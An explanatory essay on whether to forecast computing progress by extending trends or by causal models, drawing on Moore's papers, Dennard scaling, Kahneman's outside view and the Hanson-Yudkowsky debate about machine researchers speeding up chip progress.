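# Trend Extrapolation or Causal Models: How to Forecast Progress in Computing

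## Moore's law and the two ways of forecasting it

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and a chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon containing many of these switches and their wiring. Gordon Moore, a chemist who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, published the first version in 1965. People have used it ever since to forecast the amount and price of computing power years or decades ahead.

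There are two main ways to make such a forecast. Trend extrapolation extends a quantity's past curve without modelling what produces it. A causal model starts from what produces the curve: the physics of very small switches, the money firms put into factories, and the engineers and the computers that help them. Their forecasts diverge when one of these causes changes, but they can agree for a long time before that, which makes it hard to tell which method deserves credit for an accurate forecast.

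### What Moore wrote in 1965 and 1975

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) is mostly about cost. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, so each one costs less. But a larger circuit is also more likely to contain a defect that ruins it, and past some point the scrapped circuits cost more than the extra components save. The cost per component is therefore lowest at an intermediate size, which in 1965 was about 50 components per circuit. Moore expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975, which amounts to a doubling every year.

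According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore extrapolated from only five data points, from 1959 to 1964. But he also looked for physical obstacles. At the spacing manufacturers could already achieve, 65,000 components would fit into a quarter of a square inch. Raising the share of working circuits would take engineering effort but no new science. Heat would be manageable because every component in a flat circuit is close to a cooling surface. So even the original extrapolation included a short causal argument that nothing would interrupt the trend within ten years.

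Ten years later Moore took the curve apart. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, noted that annual doubling since 1959 implied a 65,000-fold increase in components per chip, and asked where it had come from. The largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area. Finer lines had raised density about 32-fold. Together that makes 640, which leaves a factor of roughly 100, and Moore credited this to "circuit and device cleverness": engineers had learned to waste less of the surface on isolation and wiring. He saw no reason for the growth in area or the thinning of lines to slow down. The cleverness was nearly used up, however. The newest memory chips, a type called charge-coupled devices, already packed their surface almost as tightly as was practical, and he allowed at most another factor of four. Without that contribution, he suggested, the doubling time might lengthen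 to two years by the end of the decade. (His own figures give something close to this: 640-fold growth in sixteen years is a doubling every 21 months.)

The two-year figure, which many people have since extended as a bare trend, therefore came from a causal model, though the model contained a mistake. Mollick (2006), in a history of the law, recounts that charge-coupled memories failed because natural background radiation disturbed them. As a result, the slowdown came almost at once instead of over five years, and the chips of the late 1970s held fewer components than Moore had predicted. Their doubling time was still about two years. Extending the 1965 trend from 1975 would have produced a much worse forecast, since ten more annual doublings lead to 67 million components in 1985, while doubling every two years leads to about 2 million.

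### The quantities that share the name

Mollick argues more broadly that Moore's law is several laws, which replaced one another as the industry changed. In 1965 it concerned the cheapest circuit to make, and in 1975 the most complex circuits on the market. By the early 1980s engineers took it to be about DRAM, a kind of memory chip whose repeating cells made it easy to design and so unusually dense. Graphs of the law stopped including microprocessors, which would have fallen below the line. The press later took up a version in which chip performance doubles every 18 months. Moore denied ever saying 18, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed (Gordon E. Moore)*, which puts the doubling time over forty years at about 24 months. A law that people restate whenever the facts change will look more accurate than any one of its versions, so a fair test must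 first specify which quantity the law predicts.

Strictly speaking, Moore's law is about the number of transistors per chip, which can rise because transistors shrink or because chips grow. Live Science's *Science history* mentions a 4-trillion-transistor chip unveiled in 2024, but that chip takes up most of a silicon wafer, so comparing it with an ordinary processor would exaggerate the progress.

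Moore was concerned with cost per transistor in 1965, and Intel's *Press Kit* still includes cost in its definition of Moore's law, in which the transistor count doubles "with minimal rise in cost". This condition matters because doubling the count doesn't make each transistor cheaper if the chip also costs twice as much.

Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor completes per second, and energy per operation is the electricity used by one switching event or one calculation. Forecasters outside the chip industry usually want to know price-performance, the number of computing operations per second that one dollar buys. Price-performance depends on all the measures above and on how well designers turn transistors into useful work.

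These curves have partly separate causes. In *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling*, Borkar (1999), who directed circuit research at Intel, compared the company's processors across several chip generations, each a step in manufacturing technology to smaller or denser transistors. Clock speed had doubled with each generation, but smaller transistors alone accounted for a rise of only 43%. Borkar attributed the rest to designs that did less work in each cycle and to faster circuit techniques. Transistor density fell short of doubling whenever Intel introduced a new processor design. A forecaster who uses one of these curves to predict another assumes that their causes will keep changing together.

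### Dennard scaling

For several decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy because of rules that Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM set out in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974). The paper dealt with the MOSFET, a transistor in which the voltage on a gate turns a current on and off in the silicon beneath it. The rules were to divide the voltages and every length in the device, including the thickness of the insulator under the gate, by the same factor κ, and to multiply the concentration of impurity atoms in the silicon by κ. Electric field is voltage divided by distance, so the field inside the device stays the same and the small transistor behaves like a scaled copy of the large one. Dennard and colleagues built devices at two scales, with κ equal to 5, and the measured current curves nearly coincided once they rescaled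 the axes.

In practice κ has typically been 1.4 per generation, according to the US National Academies, which means multiplying every length by 0.7. One such step works out as follows, with each quantity given as a multiple of its earlier value:

| Quantity | Calculation | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width, insulator thickness | | 0.7 |
| Area of a transistor | 0.7 × 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Voltage | | 0.7 |
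| Current | | 0.7 |
| Capacitance (charge held per volt) | area ÷ insulator thickness | 0.7 |
| Switching delay | capacitance × voltage ÷ current | 0.7 |
| Switching frequency | 1 ÷ 0.7 | 1.43 |
| Energy per switching event | capacitance × voltage² | 0.34 |
| Power per transistor | energy × frequency | 0.49 |
| Power density | power ÷ area | 1 |

Two transistors now fit where one did, each can switch 43% faster, and the chip gives off no more heat per square centimetre than before. All this depends on lowering the voltage. If the lengths shrink by the same amount but the voltage stays the same, the energy per switching event falls only to 0.7 of its previous value. Power per transistor is then unchanged, and with twice as many transistors in the same area, the heat per square centimetre doubles. Intel kept the voltage constant until its transistors reached 0.8 micrometres, and Borkar's data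 show the power of its processors climbing steeply until the company began to lower the voltage too.

Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without the scaling rules, a chip with ever more transistors would eventually melt. That holds over many decades, though Intel's years at constant voltage show that transistor counts could keep rising for a few generations without the rules. A plot of transistor counts does not show this dependence. Dennard and colleagues had also noticed that the small current that leaks through a transistor in its "off" state does not scale down with everything else, and this leakage later helped end Dennard scaling.

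### The arithmetic of doubling times

If a quantity doubles every T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) over t years, and its annual growth rate is 2^(1/T) − 1. For the three doubling times that have gone by the name of Moore's law, this gives:

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over 10 years | Growth over 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | 1,024-fold | 2^60, about a billion billion |
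| 18 months | 59% | 102-fold | 2^40, about a trillion |
| 24 months | 41% | 32-fold | 2^30, about a billion |

Doubling times of 18 and 24 months differ by half a year, but the ratio between the forecasts they produce doubles every six years and reaches about a thousand after sixty. After three years the forecasts differ by 41%, a gap that scatter in a handful of data points could easily hide. A short record therefore leaves the doubling time uncertain, and extrapolation turns that uncertainty into an error that grows exponentially.

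Each shrink step halves the area of a transistor, so density doubles once per generation. Borkar took a generation to last two to three years. At three years, density would grow by a factor of 2^20, or about a million, in sixty years. Larger chips account for part of the growth in transistor count beyond that. Borkar found that processors gained about 25% in area per generation, and at that rate the transistor count doubles in about 2.3 years even with three-year generations.

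### The outside view and the inside view

Arguments about how to forecast computing borrow two terms from psychology. In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a high-school curriculum about judgment and decision making. About a year in, he asked everyone to write down how much longer a complete draft would take. According to the story quoted in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how other teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert also rated their own team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished some eight years later.

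Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, called the team's own estimates an inside view, a forecast based on the plan for the case at hand, its obstacles and the ways it might unfold. The expert's answer was an outside view, which sets those details aside and uses statistics from a reference class of similar past cases. Kahneman and Lovallo argued that forecasters who anchor on plans and scenarios are too optimistic, and that the outside view is much more likely to be realistic if people apply both with equal skill.

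Kahneman gave the reasons in a later retelling, *Beware the 'inside view'*. The team had extrapolated from its first two chapters, which were easier than the others and written when commitment was at its peak. Nobody could have foreseen all the illnesses, divorces and bureaucratic problems that would delay the work. He added that the accuracy of the seven-to-ten-year forecast was surely a fluke and proves nothing by itself, but other studies found the same pattern. In one described in *Planning Fallacy*, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When the researchers asked about similar work in the past, the students said they had finished it one day before the deadline.

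Essays and textbooks have many predecessors, but the choice of reference class for a new technology is in dispute. *Inside/Outside View* imagines two people forecasting the effects of the Internet, one by comparing it with agriculture and the other with television, and neither can persuade the other. Kahneman and Lovallo conceded that the outside view does well with common events but fails to predict exceptional ones, and a quantity that has doubled thirty times is hard to count as common.

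Trend extrapolation belongs to the inside view as originally defined, although people who argue about computing often equate it with the outside view and causal models with the inside view. Kahneman and Lovallo list "extrapolating current trends" among the habits of the inside view, in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Beware the Inside View*. Extending Moore's law uses the history of a single case. To take an outside view in the original sense, a forecaster would gather many technologies that had improved steadily for decades and count how many of them kept improving at a steady rate.

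The sharpest exchange over the choice of method took place in November and December 2008, when Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the theory of artificial intelligence, argued in a long series of blog posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later collected the posts, including guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller, as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The main question was whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, which the participants called "foom". The underlying forecasting question was whether a growth rate from a period when human engineers did the work is any guide to a period when machines do it. Moore's law, in the sense of the computing that $1,000 buys, served as a test case.

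## The case for extending the graph

On 18 November 2008 Yudkowsky published "The Weak Inside View", a post named after his term for causal reasoning that yields only rough, qualitative conclusions. His main example was Moore's law. He argued that human thought had helped to produce the trend, so progress should speed up if minds running a million times faster took over the engineering, but he declined to say by how much. A commenter he addressed as Russell, apparently Russell Wallace, disagreed, and his comments contain the plainest defence of trend extrapolation in the debate.

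### Wallace's argument

Wallace began by pointing out that computers already helped to design and verify each new generation of chips, which he thought Yudkowsky had overlooked. If extra intelligence speeds up progress, the doubling time should have been getting shorter, but it had stayed the same or grown slightly longer. In Wallace's account, each generation needed more machine help than the last just to keep up the pace, because engineers had solved the easier problems first.

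That explanation is simple, but Wallace complained that people thought of it only afterwards. A forecaster who reasoned as Yudkowsky did in the early days of computer-aided design would have known that computers were about to help with design work, but not how much harder the work was about to become. The forecaster would therefore have predicted a speed-up that never came.

Wallace's point applies more generally. A past curve is the net result of everything that affected it, including causes nobody has identified, while a causal model contains only the causes its builder thought of. If people notice advantages more readily than obstacles, as Kahneman's curriculum team did, their models will tend to overestimate how fast progress will be.

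Wallace did not expect Moore's law to last forever, and he conceded that the forecast becomes less reliable the further ahead it goes. But he denied that any other method ever becomes more reliable. Causal models also get worse further into the future, and he saw no future date for which anyone could say how progress would depart from the graph. So even for sixty years ahead, he thought a doubling time of 18 to 24 months was the best available prediction and the one people should plan around. He added that those who had planned on faster or slower progress, such as the developers of the Xanadu hypertext system and the computer company Star Bridge, had failed.

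This argument works well when a forecaster has no idea which way the curve will bend. Upward and downward bends are then equally plausible, so the curve is a sensible middle estimate. The argument works less well against someone who has good evidence about the direction of the change but none about its size, as Yudkowsky claimed to have. Plans also need more than a middle estimate because, as another commenter pointed out, the variance matters. Over sixty years, even Wallace's own range of doubling times produces a very wide spread of forecasts.

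One reader of the post suggested that competition keeps the curve steady even though the problems behind it come in irregular sizes. On this account, chipmakers start spending on an obstacle before they reach it, and a firm that finds an easy improvement needs to stay only slightly ahead of its rivals, so it saves money for the next obstacle. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) considered a similar possibility, that Intel had adjusted its research spending to deliver what the industry expected of Moore's law, but he could not see how to check this from easily available data. If firms do adjust their spending this way, extrapolation should work for as long as they can keep doing so. But this explanation is itself a causal model, and anyone who relies on it should track research budgets as well as transistor counts.

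Neither man could see a systematic way to resolve the disagreement. Wallace proposed that everyone get on with their work and see who turned out to be right.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Wallace extended the curve because he distrusted explanations of it, but Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of technology, does so because he believes he can explain it. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) complained that people had always expected the future to be much like the present. His short version of the law, in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), is that an evolutionary process, whether of organisms or of technology, builds on its own earlier results. Order therefore increases exponentially, and so do the "returns" of the process, such as its speed and cost-effectiveness.

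Kurzweil told Edge that he began modelling these trends because an invention has to make sense in the world of three or four years later, when it is finished. He also called Moore's law the fifth paradigm of exponential growth in computing, since the growth began with earlier kinds of hardware, before the integrated circuit. This gives the extrapolator an answer to the objection that transistors can't shrink forever. The hardware has already changed four times, and on Kurzweil's graph the growth continued each time. However, one cause of the growth stayed the same, because human engineers with the same kind of brain did the inventing in all five periods.

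Kurzweil's graph plots the price-performance of computing, and he thinks the doubling time is shrinking. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he put it at three years at the beginning of the twentieth century, two years in the middle and less than one year when he spoke. He explained that as computing becomes better value, people put more resources into it, so it improves faster.

In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil expected computing power per dollar to grow a billion-fold in the next 25 years. It had already grown that much since he was a student at MIT, where he shared an IBM 7094 that cost tens of millions of dollars. The computer in a 2009 mobile phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful. A billion is about 2^30, so his forecast requires thirty doublings by 2034, or one every ten months. The first thirty took about forty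 years, or 16 months each. Doubling every 18 months would produce only a 100,000-fold gain in 25 years, and doubling every 24 months about 5,800-fold. Two people who both extend the graph can therefore disagree by a factor of ten thousand or more, depending on which quantity they plot and whether they draw the line straight or curving upwards.

### Yudkowsky's question to Kurzweil

Yudkowsky met Kurzweil in 2001 and asked him about one of these graphs. It extended a single historical trend to show when $1,000 would buy a computer as powerful as a human brain, then one a thousand times as powerful, and then one a billion times as powerful. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to keep extending a curve observed under human engineers past the point where there might be minds with a billion times as much computing power. Kurzweil replied that such machines would keep Moore's law going by developing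 the technologies it needed.

Yudkowsky concluded that Kurzweil treated Moore's law as primary and machine intelligence as secondary, something that would take whatever form fit the curve. He also wrote a defence of this position that Kurzweil had not given. On this defence, people have watched Moore's law continue through many generations and several types of hardware but have no experience of superintelligent machines, so the extrapolation rests on firmer observations than any theory about the machines does. In another imagined speech for the same side, he had the extrapolator complain that anyone can count the transistors on a chip, but nobody has measured the "difficulty" of designing one.

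Yudkowsky objected that the number of transistors on a chip depends on the engineers, not directly on the date, so faster engineers should produce a faster Moore's law. Kurzweil's reply seemed to require that chips become harder to improve at the same rate as the machines become better at improving them, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why they should. This coincidence would have to last for thirty doublings to get from one human brain's worth of computing to a billion. If research ability grows in proportion to computing power, each doubling must take twice as much thinking as the one before for the line to stay straight.

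Wallace would have found this less strange, since he believed that difficulty had been rising alongside machine help for decades. But in those decades the machines only assisted humans, who thought no faster than before. We can't be sure from that period's evidence what happens when machines do all the thinking.

Yudkowsky cautioned that Kurzweil had been answering on the spot, and noted researcher Anders Sandberg's suggestion that Kurzweil had since changed his position. In his 2004 statement of the law, Kurzweil already expected acceleration to continue after technology "takes full control of its own progression", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that machine researchers would merely keep an old trend on schedule.

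### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson wanted to extend a much longer history, that of the world economy, in which the growth rate itself has jumped several times. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took a series of estimates of world output by the economic historian Brad De Long and replaced the oldest figures with newer estimates of prehistoric population. This gave him 54 data points over two million years. He fitted them with three periods of exponential growth, or modes, and added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison:

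| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144-fold |

World output was actually doubling only about every 15 years. Hanson attributed the difference to a slow transition from farming to industry, which in his model was still under way. To forecast the next mode, he assumed its speed-up would resemble one of the earlier three. Dividing 6.3 years by each of those speed-ups gives doubling times between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

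The timing came from a similar comparison. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson counted nine doublings of the economy under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, which would make another transition overdue. If the industrial era lasted as long as the brain era, with its 16 doublings, the transition would come by around 2075. He thought human-level machine intelligence the likeliest cause, because labour earns most of the income in rich countries and no improvement to a single small industry could have so large an effect. Here he gave the next doubling time as a week to a month. (The article's own figures don't quite produce this: a 60- to 250-fold speed-up from 15 years gives about three weeks to three months.)

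Three transitions are very few to generalise from, and only two of them took place within an economy. The result also depends on the choice of model. Hanson also tried a plain sum of four exponentials, which fitted the data almost as closely, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%. Under that model, the next doubling time could be anything from about two and a half weeks to four years. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* complained that people who model long-run growth, including Hanson, rarely address systematically how to measure the quality of a fit.

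Even steady exponential growth within an era is open to dispute. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) studied total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. It found that, across countries and periods, productivity grows by increments that do not get larger as its level rises, and that this additive model gives useful long-term forecasts where the exponential model does not. The result does not carry over directly to total output, which also grows when people and machines are added, but it is a reason not to assume that an exponential is the natural curve to extend.

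In a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century. When Yudkowsky asked him in 2008 how surprised he would be if the series failed to continue, Hanson gave that a probability of a quarter to a half and said it would mean one or two bits of surprise. (An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits.) Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes a weaker argument from what it calls an ignorance perspective. Growth has sped up greatly over history for reasons that nobody understands well, so a forecaster should give some probability to its speeding up again, even without the fitted modes or a date.

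Hanson's outside view leads to a different conclusion about computing than Wallace's. In IEEE Spectrum, he expects that once computers make up most of the workforce and the economy grows faster, more resources will go into computers and people will use them more, so their performance will improve even faster than in the past. A forecaster who extrapolates from economic history would therefore expect chip progress to depart from its past trend.

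### Hanson's rule for new concepts

Hanson rejected the idea that he was offering a surface analogy while Yudkowsky was reasoning about deep causes. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", one of the posts that he and Yudkowsky collected, he argued that every comparison keeps some details and omits others, and that the question determines which details are useful. A hammer's weight and volume matter to somebody packing a toolbox, while its colour and texture matter to somebody hanging it on a wall. Comparing the hammer to a mask of a similar colour is therefore superficial for packing but exactly right for decorating. For the arrival of machine minds, he thought the relevant features were those that economists use to study innovation and growth.

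Two weeks later, in "Test Near, Apply Far", he proposed a rule for choosing between concepts. He thought new concepts were far too easy to invent, so people should test them on familiar cases, where they know enough to see them fail, before applying them to remote ones. He gave the example of prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. When companies asked him, as they often did, whether such markets could forecast the distant future, he said yes, but that they should test any doubts on topics with many similar forecasts over a short time and other methods to compare them with. By this standard, he preferred concepts that hundreds of economists had spent decades checking against data to those that Yudkowsky had worked out largely for himself.

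Yudkowsky asked how observers following the rule would have dealt with the arrival of human intelligence, if they could use only concepts they had already tested. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. The rule protects forecasters from attractive theories that are wrong, but it may give them no warning of something without precedent. It also offers only limited support for extending Moore's law indefinitely, because the trend has been tested many times under human engineers but never under machine researchers.

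### Ten years ahead and after machine researchers

Forecasters disagreed little over short periods. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he would not bet against someone who extended Moore's law to 2015. He called an extrapolation superficial only if the causes of the trend changed greatly during the period it covered, and he did not expect such a change by 2015. For a ten-year forecast with human engineers in charge, he and Wallace would have used the same graph, and Kurzweil would have drawn a steeper one.

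Wallace meant his argument to hold even after machines take over the research, though all his evidence came from before then. Kurzweil's law and his answer to Yudkowsky also cover that later period, while his forecast for 2034 might fall on either side of the change. Hanson's growth modes bear almost entirely on the later period, because within a mode they predict only that growth will continue as it has. The two periods differ in who does the research, so the length of a forecast matters only indirectly. If machines take over most of the work of improving chips within ten years, even a ten-year forecast has to extend past the change that worried Yudkowsky.

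## The case for reasoning from causes

Yudkowsky himself began by extrapolating. In his early writing, he followed the roboticist Hans Moravec in extending Moore's law to the date when computers would match the brain's processing power. He stopped after deciding that the date meant little. The amount of hardware a mind needs depends on how clever its designers are, unless they copy the brain's algorithms. In his post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he called Moore's law a red herring for forecasting when AI will arrive.

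Yudkowsky then made only qualitative predictions. At a conference in Oxford, Hanson suggested that they check Yudkowsky's theory against past growth curves. This surprised Yudkowsky, who had never thought that the theory should produce numbers. He later worked out a justification for leaving them out, and admitted that he had partly reached that conclusion before he had an argument for it.

### Three kinds of problem

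The justification is a division of forecasting problems into three kinds, each with its own method, which Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, set out as follows:

| Kind of problem | Example | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every part is precisely predictable | The path of the first moon rocket, or checking a chip's design before anyone makes it | Strong inside view | A calculated outcome, even for something nobody has seen before |
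| Many earlier cases had similar causes, and planners tend to be too optimistic | Finishing an essay or a software project | Outside view | The spread of earlier results, with no adjustment for reasons why this time is different |
| The problem is new under the sun, because the causes themselves have changed | Technological progress after machines smarter than people take over research | Weak inside view | Rough conclusions, and only where the evidence heavily favours one side |

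Engineers can calculate where the moon rocket will go because they know the masses, the thrust and the laws of motion. A forecaster using the weak inside view knows some of the important causes and which way each one pushes, but can't put reliable numbers on them. Yudkowsky was therefore willing to say that progress should speed up at some point, but not that its doubling time should fall by half. He doubted that even a perfect reasoner could say in advance how long an AI would need to solve a problem, because the answer might depend on features of possible solutions that nobody has explored yet.

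A single curve with stable causes, such as Moore's law from 2008 to 2015, doesn't fit neatly into any of the three rows. Nobody could calculate the chips of 2015 from known parts, and one trend is not a collection of separate cases. Yudkowsky accepted extending the graph in this case, though he thought the result less certain than a prediction of Mercury's orbit. He reserved the weak inside view for forecasts that extend past a change in the causes.

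Much then depends on who decides that a problem is new. Hanson had warned a few months earlier, in a post that Yudkowsky quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, that people usually defend an inside view by explaining why their case is exceptional. His example was the dot-com boom, when people said the old rules of business no longer applied. A forecaster who dislikes what the statistics imply can always declare the case new. Yudkowsky's safeguard was to ask whether the underlying causes had changed, but answering that takes the causal judgement that Hanson distrusted.

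### Extending a pattern past its causes

Yudkowsky was suspicious when someone extended a pattern at one level across a change in its causes at the level below without describing those causes. For example, the yearly growth in transistors per chip may come from the work of engineers. If Moore's law were a basic law of physics, the arrival of superintelligent machines would be no reason to expect it to change. But if its pace depends partly on how fast engineers think, then all the data come from brains running at one speed, so they are weak evidence about minds running at another.

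He deliberately chose an extreme example, engineers who think a million times faster. He did not estimate how much faster progress would be, and he did not predict that exponential growth would continue, since computing power might shoot up to the limits of physics and then stop. He ruled out only that such minds would make slower progress than human engineers, and said he would be "downright indignant" if that happened.

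In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky explained why he thought it physically possible for a mind to run a million times faster than a human brain. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at no more than 100 metres per second, less than a millionth of the speed of light. Each operation in the brain gives off about a million times more heat than thermodynamics requires. The faster mind would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. If Moore's law kept its old pace, each 18-month doubling would take it 1.5 million years of thought. Yudkowsky asked whether anyone still considered 18 months the best estimate of the doubling time.

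The figure covers only thinking that doesn't have to wait for the outside world. Somebody still has to build factories and test chips, and if those steps take up most of the time, a mind that thinks a million times faster gains much less. This casts more doubt on estimates of the speed-up's size than on the prediction that there would be one, which may be why Yudkowsky was comfortable predicting a speed-up but not its size. Two of his readers questioned whether fast minds would choose to speed up chip design, though neither disputed that they could. The one who credited the steady curve to competition added that an AI with no rivals might run on its original chips for a hundred years. The other thought that it might slow down deliberately to make sure its work was safe.

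Yudkowsky gave his best historical example of a causal model predicting better than a graph in 2013, using a nuclear reactor. In December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team were slowly pulling a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago. Each time they pulled it out further, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. Someone with only the graph would have expected the same from the next pull. But Fermi knew that the outcome depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The neutron count levels off if k is below one and keeps growing if k is above one. He ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that the count would not level off. It doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down 28 minutes later, a 16,000-fold increase.

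The example shows how a small change in a cause can turn one kind of curve into another. It gives less support to the weak inside view, because Fermi's inside view was strong. He had used measured quantities and a tested theory to calculate beforehand between which two layers of uranium the pile would become self-sustaining. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had a comparable understanding of how hard it is to improve a mind, and that he could hope to answer only cruder questions.

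### The Lucas critique

Economists had already seen a pattern fail when its causes changed. The Phillips curve describes a pattern in past data, in which inflation and unemployment tended to move in opposite directions. A government might conclude that it could get more jobs by accepting more inflation. But the data came from years when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was trying to hold inflation down. When it allowed more inflation in order to reduce unemployment further, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation and adjusted their plans. The curve shifted, and the United States had both high inflation and high unemployment.

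In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship observed under one policy may not hold under another, a point now known as the Lucas critique. The Phillips curve, for example, depended on what people expected, and what they expected depended on the policy, so nobody could use the old curve to predict the effects of a new policy. Lucas wanted economists to model things that would stay the same when the policy changed, such as people's preferences, the available technology and the limits on resources. From these "microfoundations" they could work out how individuals would behave under the new policy and add up the results.

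Yudkowsky applied this to chips in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Moore's law relates transistor counts to calendar time, and it held while the engineers were human. Replacing them with faster minds would be like the change in the Federal Reserve's policy. He therefore looked for deeper quantities that should stay the same after the replacement: how hard it is to build a better chip at a given level of knowledge, and how quickly researchers gain knowledge per hour of their own thinking. A forecaster who knew both could calculate a new curve for a different speed of thought.

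In the simplest such calculation, the researchers are software running on the chips they design, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Yudkowsky did not believe the resulting numbers. Haggstrom (2013) came to think the argument was a poor way to introduce the subject, because intelligent listeners quickly find its flaws and think they have refuted the whole idea.

The comparison with the Phillips curve has limits. Economists watched that curve shift, while in 2013 nobody had seen machines take over chip research. Lucas's argument also gives a reason to distrust the old curve but no way to predict the new one. And a pattern may well survive a change in its causes. Wallace had pointed out that Moore's law continued after computers began to help with chip design. The change Yudkowsky had in mind was far larger, but nobody could say how large a change would break the curve.

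A forecaster can go wrong by relying on a well-measured curve that is about to shift, or by replacing it with quantities such as "difficulty" and "knowledge", which might be stable but nobody has measured. Yudkowsky admitted that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and leave plenty of room for mistakes.

### Hanson's objection to untested concepts

Hanson worried mainly about the second way. In his post "Setting the Stage", he argued that because few other analysts had adopted Yudkowsky's concepts, it was up to Yudkowsky to show that they worked. Their conclusions depended a good deal on which concepts they used. Hanson put the chance that a single AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and he took Yudkowsky to put it at more than 10%.

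His objection also applies to chips. If nobody has measured the difficulty of chip design, forecasters can assume that it rises gently, so that machine researchers advance quickly, or steeply, so that the researchers barely keep up. Forecasters can therefore make the untested concept fit whatever they already believed.

Yudkowsky answered that any curve of rising difficulty must also fit the progress human engineers made in the past. If difficulty rose steeply enough to hold ever-faster machine researchers to the old pace, he argued, then human engineers, who never got any faster, should have made much less than exponential progress. And it would be a strange coincidence if chips suddenly became harder to improve just as machines began to do the research.

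This is a real test, so Hanson gave the concepts too little credit. But it works only if the forecaster knows how much effort went into the past progress. Human engineers did not think faster, but there were more of them and they had better tools, and Yudkowsky himself noted that Intel's research effort had grown exponentially. That growth could have hidden a steep rise in difficulty.

### Reference class tennis

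Yudkowsky (2005) had already raised his own objection to the outside view in a mailing list post, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. He argued that it needs past cases so alike that they are almost independent draws from the same distribution, and a reference class that is obvious before anyone has an answer in mind. Kahneman's curriculum team met this standard, because other teams had written curricula and an expert knew how they had fared.

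Hanson thought the standard much too strict. Even for an event supposedly unlike any other, he said, one could collect earlier predictions of such events and count how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky replied that whoever chose that class would already have a good idea of what they would find. He asked why they should not instead use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Nobody had compiled a list of the cases, so the researcher would have to decide which ones counted, and would most easily remember those that suited the thesis.

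Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, used the name "reference class tennis" for an argument in which each side answers the other's set of similar cases with a different set. His example was a dispute about machines that improve themselves. One commenter compared the expectation of such machines to past beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had never come true. Hanson compared their arrival to the beginnings of farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a comparison, he would choose the origin of life and the point at which human designers began to outdo evolution, and would conclude that business-as-usual forecasts end up looking absurdly timid. Whatever happened, somebody could say afterwards that it had obviously belonged with their preferred cases.

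Yudkowsky contrasted this with a student who has planned to finish three assignments ten, nine and ten days early, and has actually finished them one, one and two days early. If the student now plans to finish eight days early, the best prediction is about one day early. Yudkowsky compared such a forecast to drawing another ball from a barrel after many similar draws. It works because the new case resembles the old ones as closely as they resemble each other. By that standard, past doublings of transistor counts are a fairly good guide to the next doubling by human engineers, but not to one by machine researchers.

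Yudkowsky took disagreement over which reference class is obvious as a sign that people were reaching too far from the known cases. He admitted that people also disagree about which causal model is obvious, but he thought they could at least break the models into parts, judge how simple the models were and check the parts against evidence. He had no idea what to do when two people each insisted on their own reference class.

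In the discussion under the post, Hanson described the inside and outside views as two ends of a continuum. Both rely on concepts that leave out some details, and he proposed comparing those concepts by how reliable and how ambiguous they are, and how well they have worked before. He also objected that he had spent a great deal of time on Yudkowsky's arguments, so he could hardly be accused of trying to end the conversation. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson did not usually do so, but insisted that one of Hanson's posts had treated further argument as a sign of vanity.

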